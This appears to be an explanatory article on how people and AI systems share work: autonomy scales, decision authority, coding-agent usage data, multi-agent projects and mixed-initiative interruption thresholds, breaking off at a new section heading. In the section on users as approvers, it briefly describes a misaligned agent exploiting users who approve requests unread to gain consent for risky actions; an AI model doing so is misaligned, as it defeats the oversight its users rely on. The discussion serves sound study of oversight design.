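# Forms of joint work between people and AI systems, and what they mean for human agency and safety

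## What joint work with an AI system is and what forms it takes

In joint work with an AI system, a person and a program that can produce text, code, plans or decisions each do part of the same task. Researchers usually call this human-AI collaboration. Examples include a doctor comparing her diagnosis with a chatbot's, and a programmer giving an AI system a bug in the evening and reading the fix the next morning. The two cases differ in who decides, who starts each step, who does and checks each part, and what the person could still do without the software. An arrangement is a settled way of sharing a task that covers all of these questions. Software companies, employers and users design arrangements, often without noticing, and could usually have chosen different ones.

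### Early versions of the idea

The idea of joint work between people and computers predates any machine that could carry it out. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up and plotted graphs, and once spent several hours converting six sets of results on speech intelligibility into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He was the only subject and admitted that this was a poor sample. The division of labour he proposed is still the usual starting point: people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while machines do the routine work that fills the time between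 decisions.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He conceded that machines might in time outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and guessed that the partnership could last 10, 15 or 500 years before then. He also distinguished his proposal from what he called "humanly extended machines", large semi-automatic systems whose operators were there "more to help than to be helped" and did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

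Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), in which he aimed to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect working at a large screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the hillside as the architect plans the excavation, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. Engelbart listed four things that extend a person's abilities: artifacts (including computers), language, methods and training. He wanted to improve them together as one system. On this view, the same software can have quite different effects in two offices whose staff have different training and habits.

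### Basic terms

An AI assistant answers requests in conversation, while an AI agent takes its own actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (Yan, 2025), a framework for AI in group learning, illustrates the difference with a school quiz. An assistant drafts questions on a textbook chapter when the teacher asks for them. An agent also adjusts their difficulty to the students' past results, uploads the quiz, notifies the class and schedules follow-up work for those who struggle. Many products now do both, so "assistant" and "agent" describe ways of using a system as much as kinds of system.

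An agent's autonomy is how far its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. One scale divides autonomy into five levels. Autonomy is separate from capability, so designers can make a very capable agent ask for permission at every step or let a crude one run overnight unsupervised.

Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. For a person, it also means acting from one's own values and understanding. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, take their account from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, for whom people act intentionally when they know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. In the paper's example, a man sketching a robot lets an AI tool draw the arm. If asked why he shaded it that way, he can say only that the AI drew it like that. The AI's help may have improved his picture, but it reduced his agency, because he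 can no longer fully explain why the picture looks as it does.

Reliance is using the AI's contribution in place of one's own effort or judgement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a feeling. A clerk who distrusts a translation program may still rely on it to meet a deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions assume that a correct answer exists, but much of what people now ask AI systems about, such as a career move or a quarrel with a friend, has no correct answer to check the advice against. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance in such cases is harder to detect and may matter more.

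Dependence is a state in which a person can no longer do something without the AI, or no longer feels able to. Researchers do not all use the word this way. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses it more mildly, to mean routine use of a technology because it is useful, and treats it as usually reversible. Most of what the 119 software practitioners in its survey described was dependence in this milder sense. They often consulted a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) before the documentation or a colleague, but they still checked its output. Few described trouble limiting their use. The survey explored experiences and did not test skills, so it cannot show whether any respondents could still do the work unaided.

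Heavy use of an AI system is weak evidence of dependency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, does not count even an exchange of 100 messages on a complex task as dependency if the person still functions independently. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a single lapse of judgement, from dependency, a long-run pattern of substituting the system for one's own thinking, and note that each can arise without the other. A forecaster may accept one bad forecast from the system and still be good at forecasting. She may also check every forecast carefully and find, after five years, that she can no longer make one herself.

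Flourishing is living well over time. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they study parts of it: competence, self-direction, sound judgement, meaningful activity and ties to other people. A way of working with AI that doubles a person's output may leave these unchanged or damage them.

### Eight arrangements and one bus route

Suppose a city has money for one new bus route, to either the hospital or the college. A planner must recommend one and give the council reasons for the choice by the end of the month. An AI system could take part in this work in at least eight ways.

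| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who decides | What the planner loses if the AI vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Maps the stops and totals the passenger counts she asks for | The planner, at each step | Time |
| Adviser | Recommends the hospital line and gives reasons | The planner, with a recommendation already in front of her | A second opinion, and her own first opinion if she has stopped forming one |
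| Co-worker | Drafts the timetable and costs while she places stops and consults residents | The planner has the last word, but whoever drafts a part makes its small choices | The parts the AI usually writes, and some of her grasp of them |
| Tutor | Has her estimate demand, then shows her where the method went wrong | The planner chooses the route; the AI picks the exercises | Very little, if the teaching worked |
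| Critic | Objects that her draft has no late bus for hospital shift workers | The planner | A source of objections; her draft still stands |
| Agent working alone | Takes a brief, gathers data, compares forty routes and returns a finished case | The planner sets the brief and signs; the agent makes the choices in between | The whole analysis, and in time the ability to do one or check one |
| Coordinator of people | Runs the project and sends her a question when it needs a site visit or a local fact | The AI divides the work; the official who set it up chose the goal | The overall plan, since she holds only her own pieces |
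| Companion | Talks with her about a hostile public meeting and her doubts about the job | The planner; the route is not at issue | Comfort, and more than that if it has displaced colleagues and friends |

One chatbot can fill three of these roles in an afternoon. The planner asks it for passenger totals, then for its opinion, then for a draft. By evening she is editing a case that she did not build, although nobody chose to divide the work that way.

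A person can also approve a decision without having done much of the deciding. When the agent presents its case for a route, the planner can accept or refuse it, so the decision is formally hers. But the agent has already discarded thirty-nine other routes, using criteria she may never have seen. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and the criteria and to do the evaluation, so a planner who only writes the brief and signs off on the result has a smaller role than he intended. The coordinator reduces her role further, to the work that engineers could not automate, as in the "humanly extended machine" Licklider described.

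Of the forms in the table, only the tutor succeeds by making itself unnecessary. A critic leaves most of the work to the planner and is useful only if it will disagree with her, which depends on how its developers trained it. A companion needs a different standard, because over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers hardly applies to comfort. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), reliance on a companion becomes over-reliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy, whatever the amount of use.

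The roles in the bus example are hard to rank by AI agency, because how often a system starts an exchange doesn't determine how much it influences the decision. A tutor may start nearly every exchange without deciding anything about the route, while an adviser that responds only when the planner asks may determine which route is chosen. Yan does rank roles for classrooms, with four levels of rising AI agency from an instrument that obeys commands to a peer with a persistent persona, and the ranking works for his purpose.

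*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that actions can be correct separately but have wrong consequences together, particularly when neither party monitors the other well. This is also a reason to assess the pair and not each party alone. Suppose the AI estimates demand from the ticketing app, as instructed, and the planner uses the estimate in good faith. Neither has done anything wrong, but the new line misses the streets where older residents still pay the driver in cash.

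### The design space

Two systems that both count as "advisers" can differ a great deal, so researchers also use a more detailed description called a design space. It lists the choices that the builder of a system faces and the options for each. Each system is one combination of options, so the design space also shows which combinations nobody has built. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, made one because their colleagues were using terms like "human-AI teaming" and "hybrid intelligence" interchangeably for systems with little in common. They gathered properties from the literature, cut them to 17 dimensions, and revised these through interviews with nine researchers until nine dimensions remained under three headings.

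The first heading is agency, meaning control of the process and responsibility for decisions. It can lie with the human, with the AI or with both. When both have some, either a fixed rule divides it (the driver takes the city streets and the car takes the motorway) or the parties negotiate the division as they work. Under a fixed rule, the planner might reserve every question of fairness between districts for herself and leave timetables to the AI. If the AI begins placing stops by itself because she accepted its last twenty suggestions, the division has become negotiated, even if she is unaware of it.

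Interaction covers why each party communicates, what the guidance is about, how strong it is, and whether feedback is explicit (rejecting a suggestion) or implicit (ignoring it). Guidance can have three strengths. Orienting guidance shows the planner six plausible routes without comparing them, directing guidance ranks the six, and prescribing guidance names only one. Holter and El-Assady suggest that experts may need only orienting guidance, while novices may need prescribing guidance. This makes sense if the aim is to get the task done, but is less obviously right if the novice is supposed to become an expert.

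Adaptation concerns who learns during the work, how, and what. Here the scheme has no value for "nobody", because Holter and El-Assady assume that a person always learns something from interacting with a system. That assumption is generous, since the planner may learn how to phrase requests but nothing about bus demand. They acknowledge that they left human learning out of scope because it was too hard to model, so the design space covers what an AI system learns about its user more fully than what the user gains or forgets.

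Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, took the scheme further in a review of 134 papers on creative work with AI. They sorted the 106 papers that described a concrete system by how far the AI takes the initiative:

| Pattern | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passive (acts only when the user invokes it) | 18 |
| Reactive (responds to what the user does) | 34 |
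| Semi-active (starts actions under set conditions) | 12 |
| Proactive (takes independent initiative) | 9 |
| Co-operative (works alongside the user) | 33 |

About half of the systems waited for the user to act, and fewer than one in ten took independent initiative. The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Zhang and colleagues first describe semi-active systems as ones that start actions under specific conditions, then a page later as ones that give support on request. Their search also stopped at August 2024 and covered papers from research conferences, so the counts describe what academics were building then and don't show what people use today.

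Their more lasting addition is granularity, the level of detail at which someone holds authority. The planner might set the goal, such as serving people without cars, and let the software choose every stop. Or she might be free to move any stop while the software determines what counts as a good route. Zhang and colleagues separate agency from control for a similar reason. Agency concerns the intention, and control is the commands and settings that carry it out. If the planner has many sliders to adjust but none of them affects what she is trying to achieve, she has plenty of control but not much agency.

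### The dispute over "collaboration"

Holter and El-Assady describe people and AI systems as equal participants, with no attributes exclusive to either. Some critics think this symmetry is a mistake. In *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, Sarkar (2023) objects to the word "collaboration" because of how it assigns credit. Ordinary software involves creative work by the toolmaker and the user, who both get credit and pay for it. An AI system adds a third party, the people who label its training examples. Sarkar points to workers from Kenya to the Philippines who earn less than $30 a week, and to the Kenyans who labelled data for ChatGPT's toxicity filters at under $2 an hour. A planner who credits her AI collaborator with the passenger forecast overlooks these workers. Sarkar says that what looks like work with a machine is "really human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised." He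 accepts that people who use the phrase mean well, since they want AI to support workers and not replace them. But he would still call AI a tool, just as we call a hammer a tool and not the carpenter's collaborator.

The labour argument does not depend on how capable the systems are, so it is as strong now as it was in 2023. Sarkar's second argument has weakened more. He held that AI behaves differently from a human collaborator in some important respects, partly because language models learned from text alone, and he expected that to change. It is also doubtful that calling AI a "tool" solves the problem of credit. Sarkar himself says the tool model has room for only two parties, so a planner who calls the forecaster a tool can forget the labellers as easily as one who calls it a collaborator.

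Other critics argue that collaborators have roughly comparable standing as agents, and that a machine lacks this standing because people always choose its ends, however much freedom it has over the means. Those people may not be the ones who work with it. If the finance department configured the routing system to minimise cost per passenger, the planner's supposed colleague is serving the finance department's aim. The critics overstate slightly when they say "always", since training can leave a system with tendencies that no one set as a goal, such as flattery, but their warning about whose ends the system serves is sound.

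Zhang and Varshney raise a philosophical version of the doubt. On a ship in a storm, a sailor who hauls a rope without knowing the plan still acts intentionally, because he can defer to a captain who knows it and shares the aim of reaching harbour. They hold that nobody can defer to an AI that way, because it lacks consciousness and so cannot share an intention. Much of their argument depends on that premise, but a practical difficulty remains without it. If the council asks why the line skips Mill Street and no one in the planning office knows, being told that the system recommended it gives the councillors no reasoning to dispute.

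Yan agrees that AI cannot be an authentic collaborator, but defines functional collaboration by behaviour that an observer can see, such as taking turns, filling a role like critic or synthesizer, and contributing to a joint task with a good result. Engineers can design for these behaviours, and evaluators can test for them. *Assessing Open-Ended Human-Computer Collaboration Systems* lists eight properties of a successful machine partner, including robustness, which covers recovering from a misunderstanding without restarting the conversation, and mutual contribution, in which either party can take or cede the initiative. An evaluator could check whether the planner's system told her that its passenger data ended in March, or whether it handed back a choice that belonged to the council.

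The same list counts the user's satisfaction and comfort as signs of success, and a system could do well on both by agreeing with everything she proposes. Users can also coordinate smoothly with a system while being wrong about what it is. Yan's highest level includes an AI that passes for an ordinary student in a group project, and he notes the ethical problem if the other students do not know.

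The functional side is right that people can study and improve coordination without a theory of machine minds. The critics are right to ask who owns the system, who chose its objective, whose labour trained it, and who answers for a bad route. Words like "partner" and "teammate" make these questions about people easy to skip. "Tool" misleads in a different way, because it suggests something that does nothing until someone uses it, which poorly describes an agent that has rejected thirty-nine routes before the planner sees one.

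## Who decides: dividing authority between person and AI

Engineers have been trying since the 1970s to describe how a person and a machine can divide decisions. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator on a ship could move an arm with manual controls, or store a routine for unscrewing a nut and let the computer run it until the nut came loose. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible ways to divide decisions between operator and computer on a ten-level scale that researchers still use. The table gives the levels in their most common later wording and applies them to the bus route.

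| Level | What the computer does | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The planner compares routes on paper |
| 2 | Lists every option | It shows her all forty routes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows her five |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests the hospital line |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the hospital line to the council once she clicks "approve" |
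| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends the line on Friday unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | It sends the line and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | She finds out if the software rates the news worth her time |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She has no part in it |

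The steps between levels differ in size, and the one from 5 to 6 is larger than it looks. If the planner doesn't respond, the route is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so she would lose the decision during a week's sick leave only at level 6. From level 7 up she has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what she learns afterwards.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. One bus system might collect ticket data and publish timetables by itself but leave the choice of route to the planner. Another might pick the route but leave her to gather the data. The two could get the same average score. Parasuraman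 and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks. They wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a dynamic control task in which people and the system generated options significantly worse together than either did alone. Automating the selection of options lowered the operators' workload and improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening), but performance rose only slightly. One laboratory task isn't enough to determine how planners should work, but the result is evidence against the assumption that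 sharing a function is a safe compromise between leaving it to the person and leaving it to the machine.

Software teams need further distinctions because their agents can reorganise the work itself. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, list four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into smaller tasks, to start new ones, and to change who works with whom and how. They build five levels from these. An agent's level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so one agent can hold different levels at different times. The four kinds are more useful than the levels. For example, a city might let an agent split the task of estimating demand into parts but forbid it to start a review of fares. No level fits that rule, because the lowest level that allows splitting tasks also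 allows starting new ones. Hasan and colleagues illustrated the model on a tool for analysing software requirements but did not test it with users.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale for agents that work through whole projects. Each of its five levels is a role for the user. The Human Agency Scale also has five levels, but it starts from how much human involvement a task needs. To isolate autonomy, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at every level, with the same model, tools and request. The same method can be applied to the planner's agent.

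When the planner acts as operator, she runs the project and the agent helps on demand. She decides to begin with the ticket records, and the agent totals them. When she opens a spreadsheet, the agent may suggest a formula, but it enters nothing until she accepts. The controls are simple because she owns the whole workflow and only needs to call up the agent or dismiss it. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people who are building a skill. This level fails when the agent misses a judgement contained in a small step. A formula that counts only weekday passengers looks like arithmetic, but it leaves the hospital's weekend visitors out of the comparison.

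A collaborator shares both the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the planner edits it, and she handles the residents' meetings while the agent reads old ridership studies. She needs a plan she can rewrite, a way to follow the agent's progress, and a way to take over any part of its work. Handovers are the weak point because if she takes over a half-built cost model, she inherits assumptions she didn't make. Early in the project, she may also not know which tasks the agent does badly, so she can't delegate well.

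At the third level, the planner is a consultant and the agent leads. It asks her which districts worry the council and checks its sources with her. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its work or take it over. The timing of the agent's questions therefore matters a lot, since asking about fairness between districts is nearly useless once it has scored the forty routes. A late answer can also force the agent to redo every step that followed, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it should handle that.

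An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The planner lists beforehand the actions that need her consent, such as buying data or writing to the bus company. The agent shows her its plan without inviting comments, and chooses the data and the method itself. Feng and colleagues think this arrangement suits work with many low-stakes decisions. But disengaged users may approve requests without reading them, and a misaligned agent, meaning one whose aims differ from its user's, could exploit this to get consent for risky actions. The agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential. For example, the planner's list would not include leaving out passengers who pay in cash, but that choice could determine the route.

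An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. If the planner sees in the log that the agent is using a map from before the college moved, she can only stop the whole project or let it run. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody intervenes. They would consider it where people demonstrably make the result worse by stepping in, or where the agent works in a closed environment and so can't affect the outside world.

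These roles describe what the user does while the work is going on, but not who may refuse the result. Even as an observer, the planner could decline to forward the agent's report to the council. As an operator with full control of the spreadsheet, she would still have very little to decide if her director had already promised the college its bus.

### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. This is partly true by definition, since they define autonomy by what designers intend. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) instead defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, one of five dimensions that evaluators can measure. On this definition, strict permission settings don't make a capable agent less autonomous. A city buying a "highly autonomous" agent should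 ask which definition the seller is using.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for autonomy that does not separate it from capability. In an "assisted evaluation", evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user becomes a little more involved in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. If the developer then swaps in a better model and changes nothing else, the agent needs less help and its level rises, although nobody has made a new decision about autonomy. The test measures the least help an agent needs to pass, which depends largely on its capability. To find out how much user involvement the designers built in, an evaluator would have to count how often the agent stops for its user, including on tasks that it could finish alone.

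An agent's capability also limits which levels of autonomy are workable. Designers can give a capable agent little autonomy, but giving a weak agent a lot makes sense only for simple, well-defined tasks. At the middle levels, an agent needs additional skills, because to consult its user well it has to know what she can usefully tell it. Users also change the level in practice. If the planner approves every request without reading it, an agent built for an approver runs much as it would for an observer. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Developers can therefore limit an agent's autonomy, but how much it does without its user also depends on its competence and her habits.

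Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing either. This policy needs only a ceiling on autonomy, but a ceiling would limit harm less than it seems to. They point out that an agent that can generate revenue after one click of approval carries about the same risk as one that needs no approval.

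### The interdependence objection

A scale ranks systems by how much the person hands over. Matthew Johnson and colleagues raised the main objection to such scales in *Coactive Design* (2014), which presents a design method from robotics research. People and machines that work together depend on each other, and a ranking of who does what leaves that dependence out. Some of it is unavoidable, as when the agent needs a person to check whether a bus fits under the railway bridge. Much of it is optional, and designers overlook this kind more easily. The agent can estimate demand alone, but it will do better if the planner warns it that the ticketing app misses cash passengers. A system built on the rule "the agent estimates demand" may give her no way to pass that on.

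Johnson and colleagues start from the task instead. Designers break it into parts, list the abilities each part requires, and record who could do it, how reliably, and who could help. They then make sure each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. For the demand estimate, the planner would see which passengers the agent had counted, know in advance that it drops routes below a certain ridership, and could order a correction for cash fares. The planner would have this control even if the agent did every calculation. A single scale makes it hard to express that more automation need not mean less human control.

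Coactive design gives designers better advice than any of the scales, though the collaborator level of Feng and colleagues already includes part of it, with a shared view of progress and a takeover button. The scales are still useful to regulators and purchasing officers, who need a limit that fits in a contract. Coactive design can't easily provide one, because a full table of dependencies for one bus project would be long and would go out of date whenever the agent changed its plan. More mutual involvement also doesn't always help, as the control-task experiment showed when people and the system generated options together.

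### How people split decisions with a coding agent

Some agents let people divide authority in almost any way, and usage data show which divisions they choose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people held with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

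That is close to the division Licklider proposed, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. But the line between planning and execution is less clear than the percentages suggest. If the planner asks for a route that serves people without cars, she has made the planning decision. The agent then picks the census column that stands for "no car", which looks like execution but could change the winning route. Anthropic reports shares of decisions but not their importance, so the figures don't show how often this happens.

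In a typical session, the user and Claude went back and forth about four times, and each prompt set off around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. The number of actions per prompt rose to about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when users kept over 80 per cent of the execution decisions. The results on expertise make it doubtful that a long run of actions means the person has given up control, because a long run can follow from a precise plan as well as from having no plan. The model also rated, on a five-point scale, how well each user seemed to know the task, and a typical novice's prompt set off about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert's.

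Expertise here means knowledge of the task, which need not include programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 per cent of the time for people at intermediate level or above, so a working knowledge brought most of the benefit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent. If this holds outside coding, the planner's knowledge of buses matters more than any technical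 training to how well she directs the agent, and she would direct it worse if she lost that knowledge.

In the raw figures, experts' prompts lead to more than twice as many actions as novices' prompts. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 9 per cent more actions, or about 40 per cent more from bottom to top.

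The labels are a larger worry. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly could therefore make its user look like a novice, and the rating would then partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain. The success labels have a similar problem. Managers were rated slightly more successful than software workers, perhaps because directing people is good practice for directing an agent, or perhaps because they more often confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. Anthropic could check some labels against automatic records, and over 90 per cent of the sessions the model classed as creating or modifying code did show code changes. No such record exists for who made a decision, and the company notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human raters to provide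 a reliable standard.

Anthropic also did not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. The 70 per cent figure covers only interactive use, and people probably make fewer of the decisions in non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity.

### An AI that calls on people

In Claude Code, the user gives instructions and the agent carries them out. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles. Its AI system runs the project and calls on a person much as it would call on a calculator or a database. Each participant first fills in a questionnaire, which the system uses to build a profile of their abilities, knowledge and authority, including which decisions need their approval. The system then splits the task into parts and consults the person when a part requires human judgement, private information or permission.

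Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people, half of whom planned a trip within a budget while the other half outlined a story. Each participant did two comparable 15-minute tasks in varying order, one in which the AI coordinated and one in which they directed an ordinary assistant. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Travel plans scored 86.7 per cent for accuracy when the AI coordinated and 72.7 per cent when the person did. A language model scored the story outlines at 68.4 when the AI coordinated and 58.6 when the person did, and 20 independent raters also preferred the AI-coordinated outlines more often. Participants reported less mental effort on the stories when the AI coordinated, but the reduction on the travel plans was too small to rule out chance.

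The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI coordination can beat an ordinary chat on short tasks, but it doesn't show why. The coordinating system also had the participant's profile and detailed instructions on how to guide, question and encourage people, so better questions may account for some of the gain. The experiment also had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it is unclear how much the people contributed.

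Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to make the person's control more explicit. The feeling is understandable, because the system judges when a decision belongs to the person. A planner could answer all of the system's questions well and never learn that it had decided, without asking her, whether to count school journeys. Tang and colleagues reply that people remain "the ultimate locus of value", since the system's success depends on their satisfaction. That may be true of someone using it to plan a trip or write a story. But the planner is working on a goal that another official chose, for passengers who will never speak to the system, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that the route is good.

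### One person directing many agents

One person can also direct a team of agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the researcher Tianyi Peng and dozens of agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Peng limited his mathematical input to occasional high-level instructions, such as to "push" one theorem so that it would be done soon. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 30,300 theorems along the way.

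The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Feng and colleagues had foreseen this kind of trouble. They expected a team of only observer-level agents to communicate too little for anyone to steer it, and a team of only operator-level agents to stall while each waited for orders. The project recovered when it moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It maps which statements depend on which others, and the agents used this map to choose what to prove next. The important human decisions were therefore mostly about the goal and the agents' working conditions, and very few were about the mathematics. Peng is hard to place among the five roles because he gave direction as a consultant would, but the agents worked mostly on their own in between.

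He could direct them this loosely because he did not have to read 13 million lines. The proof checker Lean tested every step, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a similar case, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code without active human intervention. Carlini could check the compiler simply by testing whether it could build the Linux operating system, which it did.

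There is no such test for the bus route. If the planner assigned an agent to each of forty routes, other software could check their calculations. But she would still have to read forty well-argued cases before the end of the month and decide how much a patient's journey should count relative to a student's.

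## Who takes the initiative: suggestions, questions and interruptions

Taking the initiative means starting a step in the work. The planner takes it when she asks for passenger totals, and the AI takes it when it suggests a late bus or starts a timetable nobody requested. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) treats initiative and autonomy as separate design choices. An agent that compares forty routes overnight because the planner told it to has a lot of autonomy but shows little initiative. A spelling checker is the reverse, since it interrupts her without being asked but changes nothing until she clicks.

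Designers call a system "mixed-initiative" when either side can begin a step. If the AI never takes the initiative, the planner has to notice everything herself, including problems she doesn't know to ask about. If it takes the initiative too often, it uses up her attention. *Assistance or Disruption* (2025) cites many studies in which interruptions harmed people's memory, emotional wellbeing and work in progress.

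### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In the late 1990s, some designers wanted software agents that act for the user, and others wanted better tools that the user operates directly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to combine the two. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles and illustrated them with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want their calendar, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

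It chose between these options by expected utility, which is the value of an option averaged over the possible situations and weighted by how probable each one is. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence. The expected utility of acting is then:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, goal present) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, goal absent)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, each with its own two utilities. The system picks the option with the highest result.

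Suppose the planner's agent reads an email in which the hospital asks about buses after ten at night. The agent could redraft the timetable in her project folder, ask whether she wants a new draft, or do nothing.

| Option | Utility if she wants the draft | Utility if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

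If she wants the draft, asking is slightly worse than acting because she has to answer first. If she doesn't want it, asking wastes only a moment of her time. With these numbers, the agent should stay quiet when *p* is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78.

Suppose that acting means sending the new timetable to the bus company, which would reassign its drivers. If an unwanted action is worth −2, the expected utility of acting becomes 3*p* − 2, and the agent should act only when *p* is above 0.93. The lower threshold stays at 0.43, so the agent asks more often when the action is riskier but doesn't stay silent more often.

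The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Suppose the planner is concentrating on the budget, so an unwanted question is worth only 0.3 to her, while an unwanted draft in her folder is no worse than before. With the table's other numbers, asking is never the best option, and the agent should stay quiet up to about 0.63 and act above that. The more a question annoys her, the stronger the case for acting without asking, which is awkward for anyone who values consent.

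One solution is to wait for a better moment to offer help. Horvitz timed how long several users read a message before they turned to scheduling, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before making an offer.

Several other principles reduce the harm done by a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly and to refine its results. A system that is unsure should do less but do it correctly, so LookOut displayed the whole week when it couldn't work out the day. If nobody answered its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, which Horvitz compared to the behavior of a "courteous butler". He also wanted systems to remember recent exchanges, keep learning about the user, and offer help only where it adds real value over doing the job by hand.

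The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If the agent puts *p* at 0.9 in cases where the planner wants the draft only 60 per cent of the time, it will act, for an expected utility of 0.6, when asking would have given 0.76. LookOut had an easier job than a general agent because it had to recognise only one kind of goal. The formula also counts only goals that the user already has, but a suggestion can create a new one. The planner may not have thought about a late bus until the agent proposed it, and she may then want one for good reasons or because the draft is already there.

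Someone also has to choose the utilities. LookOut let users change its default values or set the two thresholds directly. A company that gains when people use its agent more has a reason to underestimate the harm of interrupting them.

### How people respond to unrequested help

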